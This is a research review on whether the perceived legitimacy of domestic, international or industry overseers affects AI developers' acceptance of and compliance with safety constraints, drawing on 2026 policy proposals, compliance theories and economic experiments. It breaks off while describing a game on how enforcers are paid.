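# Does the perceived legitimacy of the overseer affect acceptance of AI safety constraints?

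## What the question means and what would answer it

AI safety constraints are rules or commitments that limit how people develop, test or release artificial intelligence. A constraint's overseer is the body that sets, checks or enforces it, such as a government, an international organisation or an association run by the AI industry. Practitioners are the researchers, engineers and managers who build AI, and the companies that employ them. They may accept a constraint more readily, and keep to it more faithfully, if they think the overseer has the right to impose it. Or they may care only about how burdensome the constraint is and what happens to those who break it.

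Consider a company with a new model almost ready for release. An overseer tells it to give outside testers access to the model for 30 days first. The overseer could be an agency of the company's own government, an international inspectorate, or a standards body that the company and its competitors pay for. Suppose the tests, the testers' access, and the fine for refusing are the same in each case. A company that weighs only costs and penalties should then give every overseer the same answer. Political philosophers can debate whether the company has good reason to answer differently, perhaps because it owes its own elected government an obedience that it does not owe its competitors. Finding out whether it would actually answer differently requires evidence.

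The case resembles current proposals. By July 2026, the chief executives of three leading AI developers had endorsed outside testing before release, but each proposed a different overseer, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the one that certifies American aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum, which Axios compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under federal supervision, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

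### Three kinds of overseer

A domestic overseer is a national or subnational authority of the practitioner's own country. For American developers, the federal government took on part of that role in June 2026 with the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

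An international overseer is a body that several states create, or a regional one such as the European Union. The EU is also a foreign regulator for companies based outside the region. No worldwide inspectorate for AI exists, but in September 2026 leaders from about twenty countries asked UN member states to explore one. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), describes an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Verification means using inspections, records or technical means to check that a party is keeping an agreement.

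An industry overseer is a body that the firms under it create, run or pay for. These bodies differ in their powers and in how much government oversight they have. Lawfare distinguishes supervised self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA from voluntary self-regulation by their statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body that would have federal oversight from the start and could later become compulsory for the US market. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that, that September, the three companies were planning a body with no government oversight. Both would be industry overseers, but a developer could easily think one was entitled to give orders and the other was not.

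Real arrangements also fit more than one category. Altman's forum would be partly domestic to a company in San Francisco and plainly foreign to one in Paris. In September 2026 the White House hosted a voluntary accord, and President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" under it (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

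### Legitimacy and its neighbours

Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those under an overseer, that it has the right to impose rules and that they ought to obey it. Engineers may see an agency as an intruder even if it has a valid mandate from an elected parliament, and they may defer to a body with no legal standing. Whether an overseer deserves obedience is a separate, normative question that surveys and experiments cannot settle.

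Liking an overseer is also different from considering it legitimate. A developer may like an industry body because it is lenient, but that will last only until the first unwelcome ruling. Perceived legitimacy shows in how developers respond to such rulings. A company that believes an agency has the right to decide will hold back a model that the company itself considers safe, because the agency has said no.

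Survey questions often fail to separate trust in an overseer's competence from belief in its legitimacy. A developer may think government testers are the best available and still deny that they have the right to delay a release. Another may accept the government's right to decide but expect it to decide badly. A respondent who says she "trusts" a body to regulate AI could mean that it is competent or that it has the right to regulate.

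Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an authority makes decisions and treats people. Researchers usually divide it into four parts. Voice is the chance to put one's case before the decision. Neutrality means that the authority decides on the facts and applies the same criteria to everyone. Respect covers courtesy and regard for people's rights, and trustworthy motives means that people believe the authority is sincerely trying to do right by them. In the testing case, a developer has voice if it can dispute a finding before the testers publish it, and it sees neutrality if its rival faces the same benchmark. Procedural justice differs from getting one's way, since a company can lose its case and still think the procedure was fair. It also differs from legitimacy, which concerns an authority's entitlement rather than its conduct, though procedural justice may well increase legitimacy.

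Some of the 2026 proposals try to build these qualities in. Altman's forum would offer "expert and impartial analysis" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Hassabis's standards body would write its first tests in consultation with the leading developers and later replace them with tests the developers cannot see, so that nobody can tune a model to pass. The second step gives developers less voice in order to gain neutrality. Whether developers would consider that fair is an empirical question that can't be settled from the design alone.

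### A ladder of outcomes

"Accepting" a constraint can mean several things, and they run from cheap to demanding.

| Rung | In the testing case | What could produce it without legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated support | An engineer tells a pollster that she favours testing by this body | Talk is free; she wants to sound responsible |
| Signing | The company puts its name to a testing commitment | Good publicity; hope of heading off a stricter law |
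| Compliance on paper | The company engages testers and files their report | Fear of a fine; a narrow reading of the rule |
| Compliance when unobserved | The company hands over the real model, with nothing disabled, and does not quietly use it in-house first | Its own worries about safety; habit |

Acceptance means agreeing to a constraint, either by stating support for it or by signing it, and covers the first two rungs. Compliance covers the other two and means doing what the constraint requires, including when nobody is checking.

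A result on one rung does not carry over to the next, because the burdens of acceptance change and the people who decide often change too. An engineer who answers a survey, for example, does not sign agreements for her company. Signing also commits a company to less than it may seem to. The firms in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

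The last step, complying where nobody can check, is the hardest to secure. Deterrence, which is compliance produced by the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty, can get a company to complete the paperwork, but it fails where violations can't be seen. For example, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in November 2026, commits the developers among them to implement mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, when outsiders would ordinarily see nothing. If legitimacy matters anywhere, it should matter here, since a person who believes in a rule has a reason to follow it when nobody is watching. Unfortunately, this is also the step that researchers find hardest to observe.

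The ranking of overseers can even reverse between rungs. A company may readily sign an agreement with a body it expects to ignore, but refuse to sign with one it takes seriously because it expects to have to keep its commitments. It may also lobby against a statute for two years and then comply with it fully. A poll in which engineers prefer a domestic overseer by a wide margin therefore does not show which overseer they would obey.

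### People, companies and states

A company's directors, lawyers, investors and engineers may disagree about whether a regulator has the right to interfere, and the company's response comes out of their bargaining. The directors usually decide whether to sign, but the engineers decide each day whether to log an awkward result or run another unreported experiment, so the engineers' view of the overseer may matter more on the upper rungs than on the lower ones. The Paris text allows for a split between directors and engineers, because its governments promise confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns without retaliation.

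States are a third kind of actor. An international institution typically binds governments, which then legislate for companies. A Finnish developer might thus encounter an international rule as a Finnish statute enforced by Finnish officials, and never form an opinion of the institution behind it. Governments also have motives that companies lack, such as national security and standing among other states. Evidence that states respect an international inspectorate is therefore useful for judging whether governments would admit inspectors, but it is weaker evidence about what a laboratory would do once they arrived.

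### The ideal test

The quantity to measure is the source effect: the change in acceptance or compliance when only the overseer changes. Write Y(A, r, p, c) for the share of developers that comply with rule r when overseer A imposes it, with expected penalty p and cost of compliance c. The source effect of A compared with B is then

Y(A, r, p, c) − Y(B, r, p, c).

An ideal test would randomly assign many developers to overseer A or B, keep r, p and c the same throughout, and record what the developers did on every rung of the ladder, including the unobserved one. Nobody can run this test on frontier AI companies, because governments do not assign jurisdiction at random and there are too few companies. With half a dozen of them, chance differences between the two groups would hide all but a very large effect.

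Even if acceptance differed between overseers whose constraints were identical on paper, legitimacy might not be the cause, because people also expect different overseers to behave differently. A developer may not believe that an international inspectorate would keep its secrets as well as the national agency, even when told so, and may therefore expect more harm from the same constraint. To show that legitimacy causes the difference, a researcher would have to ask participants what they believe about the overseer's right to make rules, and separately about its competence, its strictness and how likely it is to leak secrets. Another way is to keep the same overseer and change only something that bears on its right to rule, such as whether it consulted developers before writing the rule.

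In real cases four other things usually change along with the overseer.

The first is the content of the rule. The executive order and the Hassabis plan both begin with voluntary access for up to 30 days, but the order's benchmarking is classified and concerns cyber capabilities, while Hassabis also wants tests for biological threats and signs of deception. National AI safety institutes also have national security information that developers lack, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. A company may therefore prefer the government's test simply because it is a better test.

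The regimes also differ in enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's proposal, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails, with OpenAI's, under which the evaluator could not block one. The executive order disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licence. If developers obeyed a regime like Anthropic's more than the others, the power to stop a release would explain it at least as well as any belief about the overseer's right to impose constraints.

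The burden of oversight includes fees, delay and staff time, and for an AI developer, the risk to trade secrets. The executive order makes government access subject to confidentiality, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections, which suggests that its drafters expected companies to worry even about their own government. An inspectorate with staff from rival states would worry them more. The burden is also uneven. Axios observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while start-ups would find it much harder.

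Finally, the developers who join a regime may be those who would have complied anyway, a problem called selection. Suppose that four of ten developers would submit to testing whatever happened. A voluntary industry body enrols those four and reports perfect compliance. A statute covers all ten, and seven comply. The industry body has the better record, though it changed nobody's behaviour and the statute changed that of three companies. The signatures of 2026 could be misread in the same way. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear among the Paris signatories that Government.nl lists. The two texts ask for different things, and staying out of them carried different risks, so the lists don't show that the other four respect Washington but not a gathering of foreign leaders.

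Few studies have run anything like the ideal test on AI practitioners, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields. Experiments that change who makes or enforces a rule are closest in design because the researcher controls the rule and the penalty, but the participants seldom have a company at stake. Surveys of regulated professionals and firms reach people with real obligations, but they mostly measure legitimacy and compliance together, which makes it hard to determine which caused the other. Research on international rules combines experiments on citizens with the records of states that chose their own treaties. Histories of arms control inspection are far from the ideal design because everything varies at once between cases, but they sometimes reach the top rung, when later inspections or archives reveal what a government did when it thought nobody could see. Studies of industry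 self-regulation can compare members with non-members, but they have to account for firms choosing whether to join. Polls of AI researchers cover the right people but measure the lowest rung. The conduct of AI companies under actual constraints involves the right actors and real stakes, but all four confounders change together.

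## Theories of why the source of a rule might matter

The overseer itself matters only if something besides costs and penalties influences a developer's decision. Psychologists, tax researchers and scholars of international relations have proposed several such influences, and their theories differ on which overseer a developer would obey most readily.

### Fair treatment and the duty to obey

The psychologist Tom Tyler gave the best-known answer in his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, which draws on surveys of Chicago residents. He argued that people's decisions to comply depend mainly on whether they believe the forbidden act is wrong and whether they believe the authorities are entitled to obedience. Tyler concentrated on the second belief, perceived legitimacy, because police and courts can influence it more easily than people's morals. He found that it depends heavily on whether people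 think the authorities follow fair procedures, and that people judge procedures mostly by something other than whether they got what they wanted. In his theory, fair treatment raises perceived legitimacy, which leads people to comply voluntarily.

An engineer who thinks it wrong to release an untested model will want it tested no matter who requires the test. The source of a rule can matter when she considers the rule mistaken, because seeing the overseer as legitimate gives her a reason to follow it anyway. *Obeying the Law in America* reports that nearly all Americans, when asked, accept a duty to follow even laws that seem wrong to them. But these are only stated views about the law in general, and someone who feels bound by a statute may feel no such duty towards a standards body that her employer pays for.

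Tyler, in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, argues that deterrence is costly and does little to make people comply, and that authorities do better by engaging people's values. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, add that threats can undermine people's own commitment to rules. They define legitimacy as a sense of obligation plus trust and confidence in the authorities, a broader definition than belief in the right to rule.

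If fair procedures make AI developers more willing to defer to an overseer, an international inspectorate could earn as much deference as a national agency by hearing companies' objections and applying the same benchmarks to all of them.

### Standing in a shared group

Tyler and Allan Lind also tried to explain why people care about fair treatment even when a decision goes against them. According to their group-value account, people draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, and they treat an authority's conduct as evidence of their standing in the group. A respectful hearing suggests to them that they count as full members. But this matters only to people who care about the group the authority represents. Others would judge the authority mainly by what they gain or lose from its decisions.

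Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996), in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*, tested this at a US public-sector organisation. They mailed a survey to members of four ethnically based work unions and analysed responses from 221 employees who described a conflict with a supervisor of a different ethnicity. The employees rated how fairly the supervisor had treated them, how favourable the outcome was, and how willingly they had accepted the decision. They also reported how strongly they identified with the organisation and with their ethnic group.

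Among employees who identified strongly with the organisation, fair treatment predicted acceptance with a weight of 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a favourable outcome. (A weight of 0.54 means that acceptance rises by 0.54 standard deviations when fair treatment rises by one standard deviation and the outcome stays the same.) Among those who identified weakly, the weights were 0.32 for fair treatment and 0.42 for the outcome. The gap was widest among 62 employees who identified strongly with their ethnic group but weakly with the organisation. Their weights were 0.71 for the outcome and 0.11 for fair treatment, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Employees who identified strongly with both groups responded much like those who identified strongly only with the organisation.

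This suggests that fair procedures should do less to increase acceptance of an international overseer among AI developers who feel no attachment to any community beyond their own country. Patriotism alone should not be an obstacle, since people can be loyal to both their country and a wider community. Similarly, an engineer who identifies with her profession may respond to fair treatment from an industry body, while one who feels alienated from her own government may judge a domestic agency only by its rulings.

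The study only weakly supports extrapolating this far. Only 29 percent of those surveyed replied, and a supervisor is very different from an international inspectorate. The difference between 0.54 and 0.32 could also be due to chance, since the interaction between identification and fair treatment was not significant for acceptance of decisions. It was significant when Huo and colleagues compared the 62 employees with those attached to the organisation. Huo (2005) reports a similar pattern in a survey about police and other legal authorities. Because the data are correlational, fair treatment may have caused employees to identify with the organisation. If so, an international overseer could build the attachment it lacks by treating sceptical developers fairly, though at first this would do little to increase their acceptance of its decisions.

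### Trust and power

In *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance*, Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008) propose a theory in which voluntary compliance and deterrence work together. They wanted to explain why audits and fines have inconsistent effects. In one field experiment they review, the threat of a close examination made taxpayers with low and middle incomes more compliant but those with high incomes less compliant.

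The "slippery slope" framework of tax compliance has two dimensions, power and trust. Power is taxpayers' perception that the authority can detect and punish evasion, and trust is their opinion that it is benevolent and works for the common good. Power leads to enforced compliance and trust leads to voluntary compliance. If both are low, people evade as much as they can.

Trust in an authority matters most when the authority has little power to enforce its rules. An authority with maximum power can make everyone comply, even if they don't trust it. Likewise, people who trust an authority completely will comply whether or not it can catch them. For AI, this means trust should make little difference to whether a company publicly releases an untested model, which any regulator would notice, but much more difference to what the company does with the model in-house.

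Power and trust also change each other. Honest taxpayers can feel distrusted when audits are frequent or inquisitorial, but they can come to trust the authority more when it punishes cheats. The framework is named for the danger of a downward spiral, in which a taxpayer who distrusts the authority sees an ordinary audit as hostile and feels justified in hiding income, which leads to a harsher audit. Kirchler and colleagues think an upward spiral is harder to achieve because trust is easier to lose than to gain.

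Trust can also increase an authority's power, for example when people who support it report corporate tax evasion. Similarly, if AI engineers tip off an overseer they trust, their employer may comply because it fears detection, even if its directors feel no duty to. Trust in this framework differs from legitimacy because it concerns an authority's intentions, not its right to rule.

### Rules between states

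Scholars of international relations have long debated why governments follow rules when no higher authority can reliably punish them. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Hurd (1999) distinguishes three reasons a state may obey a rule. It may fear punishment (coercion), find the rule useful (self-interest), or believe that it ought to obey (legitimacy). Thomas (2013) also separates legitimacy from habit. This distinction matters for AI companies because a developer may keep running a test only out of habit.

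Hurd says that belief in a rule's legitimacy may come from its substance, the procedure that created it, or its source. If developers accept a testing rule because of its substance, a different overseer could take it over without reducing compliance. The international lawyer Thomas Franck argued that a rule exerts more pull towards compliance when its text is clear, it has a recognised pedigree, and it is consistent with other rules. He also thought that a community must define what counts as the right process, so his theory, like the group-value account, implies that an international overseer needs a community behind it.

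Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this statistically, but give three reasons to find it plausible. Officials save effort by following an established rule instead of recalculating its costs and benefits, governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, and they feel obliged to keep their word. On this view, most breaches come from ambiguous wording, limited capacity, or the time it takes to make large social and economic changes.

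One of their examples shows how loosely an ambiguous rule can be interpreted. In the 1980s the United States wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, but a treaty with the Soviet Union banned testing "components" of such systems. The Defense Department set up a legal unit that checked each proposed test against detailed internal rules, and the government maintained that it was complying. But the rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. An AI company could similarly convince itself that an internal trial was not a "deployment".

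A government's capacity matters most when a treaty aims to change what private companies do. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions has to pass laws and enforce them on power stations and drivers. A government that promises to have AI models tested may have no one able to test them. Its developers would then break the international rule without rejecting the body that made it.

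Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only mean that the rules are shallow. They compare treaties to a school orchestra's repertoire. An orchestra that loses most of its rehearsal time can avoid making more mistakes by switching to easier pieces. States also choose what they sign, so a good compliance record may show only that they promised little. Their test is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

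Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they had no agreement. Cheating becomes more tempting as the agreed tariff cut gets larger. A 5 percent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. They conclude that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. This implies that an AI company's perfect compliance with a testing rule is weak evidence about the overseer if the company already ran the same tests for its own purposes.

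### One firm's choice

A simple model makes it easier to compare these motives. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured a company's sense of duty in units that can be added to a fine. Suppose that a firm complies when

c ≤ pF + L,

where c is the cost of complying, p the chance of detection, F the penalty and L the firm's felt duty to obey. Let c = 10, p = 0.2 and F = 30, so that the expected penalty pF is 6. A firm with L = 5 complies, because 6 + 5 = 11. A firm with L = 2 does not, because 6 + 2 = 8. If p rises to 0.3, the expected penalty becomes 9 and the firm with L = 2 complies as well.

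The model reproduces a central feature of the slippery slope framework. Once either pF or L reaches 10, the other makes no difference. Compliance is hard to achieve when nobody is watching. If p = 0, even the firm with L = 5 breaks the rule. Both firms would still follow a shallow rule with c = 2, but Downs and colleagues warn against reading too much into this pattern.

Changing the overseer can alter every term except the nominal penalty. The table uses invented numbers for a single firm, whose felt duty towards its domestic agency is set at 2.

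| Overseer | p | F | c | L | pF + L | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic agency | 0.2 | 30 | 10 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Industry body whose testers know where to look | 0.3 | 30 | 10 | 2 | 11 | Yes |
| Industry body with cheaper tests | 0.2 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| International body that the firm respects more but trusts less with its secrets | 0.2 | 30 | 13 | 6 | 12 | No |

Under either industry body, the firm starts to comply even though its sense of duty has not changed. Under the international body, its sense of duty triples, but the extra risk to its secrets cancels most of that gain, and the firm still falls just short of complying. Observers therefore cannot infer what happened to L from whether the firm's behaviour changed.

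A single observation gives only a bound on L. If a firm complies when c = 10 and pF = 6, its L must be at least 4. A researcher could estimate L more precisely by varying the chance of detection, p, to find where the firm changes its behaviour, which happens at p = (c − L)/F. This point is about 0.17 for the firm with L = 5 and 0.27 for the firm with L = 2. If the same firm switched at different points under two overseers, with c and F unchanged, the researcher could use the difference to calculate how much more duty it felt towards one than the other.

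Hurd would object to adding duty to a penalty in this way. He argues that an actor who accepts a rule as legitimate sees its own interests differently and so does not experience obedience as a sacrifice. The model better describes a firm that feels some obligation but still weighs what it would lose by complying. Hurd agrees that compliance looks the same whatever the motive, so researchers need evidence about motives as well as conduct.

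### Regulators and users as players

The inequality treats the overseer's behaviour as fixed. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) instead models regulators as players with interests of their own. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. Players copy others in the same role who are earning higher payoffs. When a user adopts the system, the payoffs are as follows.

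| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Complies | Does not enforce | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Violates | Enforces | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| Violates | Does not enforce | εb_U | b_P | b_R |

Here b_U is the user's benefit from a safe system, and ε is the fraction of it that remains if the system is unsafe, which can be negative. The developer earns b_P from a sale, pays c_P to comply and loses u if punished. The regulator receives funding b_R, pays c_R to enforce and spends a further v on punishing a violator. If the user doesn't use the system, they get nothing, a compliant developer still loses c_P, and an enforcing regulator still loses c_R.

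Let x be the share of users who adopt and z the share of regulators who enforce. Developers do better by complying when

uxz > c_P.

In one set of simulations, the penalty u is 1.5 and the cost c_P is 0.5, so if every user adopts, more than a third of regulators must enforce before compliance is worthwhile. But in the basic model regulators always save money by not enforcing, so enforcement disappears, and compliance then does too. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because no regulator imposes it.

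Alalawi and colleagues examine two remedies. One is to reward regulators for catching violators. This can work for a time, but it can also produce a cycle in which developers start to comply, regulators have no one left to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns. The other is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, so that a lax regulator loses its funding. With b_R = 4, this can sustain safe development when the cost of enforcement is 0.5, but not when it is 5.

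The model has no term for felt duty, so the developers in it behave like firms with L = 0. The source of a rule could still affect them through their customers. If customers trust products that a national agency has approved but ignore an industry body's certificate, the agency has more reason to enforce and developers have more reason to comply. A company might obey the agency more readily because its customers consider the agency legitimate, even if its managers do not.

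### Predictions for each overseer

The table applies the theories to the three kinds of overseer. The entries are inferences, because none of the theories was written to compare these overseers for AI.

| Theory | Domestic overseer | International overseer | Industry overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler's chain | Gains compliance if developers find it fair | Gains as much from equal fairness | Gains as much, if it can seem neutral between competitors |
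| Group-value account | Fairness pays among those who identify with the country | Fairness pays less among those with no wider attachment | Fairness pays among those who identify with the profession or industry |
| Slippery slope | Trust matters little where the state can detect and punish | Trust matters a great deal, unless states give the body strong powers | Trust matters most if membership is voluntary |
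| Franck | Clear statutes with a recognised pedigree do best | Needs a process that a community of states accepts | Weak pedigree unless a statute supports it |
| Chayes and Chayes | Breaches come from vague rules or too few experts | Breaches also come from governments unable to apply the rule | Expertise reduces breaches, if the rules are clear |
| Downs and colleagues | Can impose deeper rules, but must enforce them | High compliance with shallow rules | High compliance with shallow rules that members chose |
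| Alalawi and colleagues | Developers comply if it enforces and users respond | The same | The same, but the body needs a reason to catch its own funders |

The theories differ most clearly in a few situations, such as when a developer receives a careful hearing and then loses. Under Tyler's chain, the developer should be more willing to comply than after a curt refusal, whichever overseer heard the case. Under the group-value account, a hearing before an international body should increase willingness to comply much less among developers who feel no attachment beyond their own country.

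Another test is to vary the chance of detection. If the slippery slope framework is right, the gap in compliance between a trusted and a distrusted overseer should widen as violations become harder to detect. In the AI regulation game, overseers that enforce equally and have the same effect on customers should get the same compliance. If Downs and colleagues are right, members of an industry body with a perfect compliance record should start breaking its rules once it demands something they would not have done anyway, unless it also strengthens its penalties.

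## Experiments that change who makes or enforces a rule

In a laboratory game, researchers can keep a rule and its penalty the same and change only where the rule comes from. Economists have used such games to test whether people follow a rule more faithfully when they chose the rule or the person who enforces it. Criminologists and tax researchers have also run trials outside the laboratory. In most of these, they kept the same authority but had it treat people more fairly.

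### A fine that players choose or a computer imposes

Selection is a problem in these games too, since people who vote for a rule might have followed it anyway. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, solved this by letting a computer overrule some of the votes.

The participants were 276 students at Brown University, in groups of four. In each round, every student played a prisoner's dilemma with another member of the group. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine players who defected against a cooperating partner, and then played ten more rounds. The table gives a player's earnings in points, at 50 points to the dollar.

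| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, no fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

The fine takes 12 points from a player who defects against a cooperating partner, so cooperating with such a partner now earns 2 points more than defecting. If the partner defects, cooperating still earns 30 points less. A player who cares only about money should therefore cooperate only when at least 94 percent sure that the partner will too. Because the fine alone does not determine what people will do, its origin could also affect their choices. The instructions never mentioned fines or taxes, so the students were reacting to a change in payoffs without the moral language that surrounds real laws.

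After each vote, the computer decided at random whether to count it. If the vote counted, the majority won; otherwise, the computer decided at random whether the fine would apply. The students learned whether their votes had counted and whether there was a fine, but not how many people had voted for it. As a result, some supporters of the fine got it through their group's vote, and others got the same fine from the computer's random choice. Because the votes that counted were picked at random, the two sets of supporters should have been alike in other respects. The cleanest comparison is from the first round after the vote, before anyone had seen how their partners would respond.

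| Share cooperating in that round | Fine, by vote | Fine, by computer | No fine, by vote | No fine, by computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Voted against it | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| Everyone | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

Among students who supported the fine, cooperation was 24 points higher when the fine was chosen than when it was imposed. This is a source effect in the strict sense, because only the origin of the fine differed. The difference among all students was 22 points, but that figure is misleading because supporters made up 76 percent of the students in groups that chose the fine and only 52 percent in groups that had it imposed. Where there was no fine, supporters cooperated equally often whether or not their votes had counted, so having their votes count did not by itself make them more cooperative.

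Dal Bó and colleagues also worked out why cooperation was 55 points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted it down. Differences in who belonged to the groups explain about 4 of those points. The fine would have produced about 36 even if the computer had imposed it, and the remaining 14 arose because the group had chosen it.

The students who voted against the fine are the better test of legitimacy, because a belief that the majority has the right to decide should affect even those who lost the vote. At first, they cooperated no more under a fine their group had chosen than under one the computer imposed. However, only 17 opponents were in groups that chose the fine, and the standard errors are consistent with a true difference of about 25 points in either direction. Opponents cooperated more under the chosen fine for several later rounds, partly because they kept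 meeting supporters who cooperated.

Another possible explanation is that players infer from a successful vote that their partners are probably supporters, which makes it safer to cooperate. To check this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran new sessions with 148 students, who learned whether at least two people in their group had voted for the fine. Among supporters who knew this but had the fine imposed on them, 62.5 percent cooperated, still well below 82 percent. Such information could explain only about a fifth of the original effect.

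A vote might also help people coordinate, by making cooperation the obvious choice for everyone. *The Democracy Effect*, a later working paper, gives this idea some support. It confirms the original result with a different statistical method, but finds no effect in a second experiment, in which people's pay for a task did not depend on anyone else's effort. If coordination is the reason, a vote among AI companies should help most with commitments that hurt a company only if its rivals break them, such as delaying a release. It should help less with recording an awkward test result, which hurts a company about as much whatever its rivals do.

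### Weak penalties and reluctant groups

Voluntary agreements usually carry weak penalties. Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, studied what they call mild law, meaning a rule that is profitable to break despite the penalty. Their participants played a public goods game, in which each player chooses how much to put into a common fund. Everyone gains from the fund, but each player would earn more by keeping their own money and benefiting from what others contribute.

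In Tyran and Feld's experiment, a law with mild sanctions failed to achieve compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much better when the players had voted for it. Tyran and Feld attribute the improvement to expectations, because voting for the law led players to expect others to contribute, and people tended to comply when they expected many others to do so. This fits the coordination account better than it fits a felt duty to obey. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that selection may also explain part of the improvement.

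*The Hard Problem of Cooperation* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2012) shows that a group that makes its own rules may fail to cooperate. The experimenters first sorted players into cooperative and uncooperative groups based on their behavior in a public goods game. The groups then played under an institution with rules, monitoring, rewards and punishments. When the players could not change the rules and the punishments were high, even the uncooperative groups generally obeyed rules that demanded large contributions. When the players developed the institution by voting, the uncooperative groups did not reach high levels of cooperation.

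These results suggest that, under an industry overseer, companies may keep a rule better if they voted for it, but the companies that most need a strict rule are the least likely to vote for one. An experiment misses this problem if it starts after a group has adopted a good rule and then measures how well the group keeps it.

### Elected and randomly chosen monitors in Uganda

People may also respond to how an overseer got the job of enforcing rules. *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (Grossman, 2011) describes an experiment with about 1,540 members of 50 Ugandan farmer associations. In real life, these associations have to solve problems similar to those in the experiment, such as getting members to sell their crops together. Grossman also published the experiment with Delia Baldassarri.

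Groups of about ten farmers played a public goods game for six rounds. In each round, a farmer received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage in total, and decided behind a cardboard screen how many to contribute. The researchers doubled the contributions and shared them equally. In 50 sessions, nobody could punish anyone. In the other sessions, one farmer became a monitor after the second round and could pay one coin to take three from a player whose contribution seemed too low. A lottery picked the monitor in 48 sessions, and the farmers elected one by secret ballot in 49. Monitors saw the amounts but not who had given them, and they did not contribute to the fund or receive a share of it.

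Farmers contributed 15 percent more under a randomly chosen monitor than with no monitor, and 25 percent more under an elected one. The 9 percent difference between the two kinds of monitor was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), and it appeared in the first round with a monitor, before the farmers had seen any punishment. Farmers who lost coins as punishment also raised their next contribution by more when the monitor was elected (almost one coin on average) than when the monitor was randomly chosen (0.57 coins).

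Grossman attributes the difference to legitimacy, which he defines as feeling obliged to follow an authority and accepting its right to govern. Elections could also have worked by picking better monitors. Elected monitors were more likely to be male, wealthier, better educated and born in the village. But among the randomly chosen monitors, none of these characteristics predicted how much their groups contributed. Elected monitors had also been no more generous than the others in the rounds before their election.

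Farmers may have given more under elected monitors because they expected them to be stricter, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Grossman found that elected and random monitors punished about the same number of players when they faced similar sets of contributions. In their first round, though, the lowest contribution that elected monitors left unpunished averaged 4.0 coins, against 2.9 for random monitors. He considers this only weak evidence that elected monitors were stricter. But because he infers the feeling of obligation from the contributions themselves, his results cannot fully separate it from fear of a fine.

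Even if electing the monitor helped because it made the monitor legitimate, legitimacy added less than enforcement did. Introducing a monitor whom nobody had chosen produced a larger gain than replacing that monitor with an elected one. If the same holds for AI, an inspectorate that developers had no say in choosing would be much better than none, and one they had helped to choose would be somewhat better still.

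### How enforcers earn their money

The Ugandan monitors lost money whenever they punished somebody. Many real enforcers gain from punishing people, as when an agency keeps the fines it collects. *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2015) uses a game to measure how the public reacts to such arrangements. One player is the authority, and the others, called citizens, contribute to a public good. The authority can then target one citizen for punishment, and the remaining citizens choose whether to help or hinder the authority.

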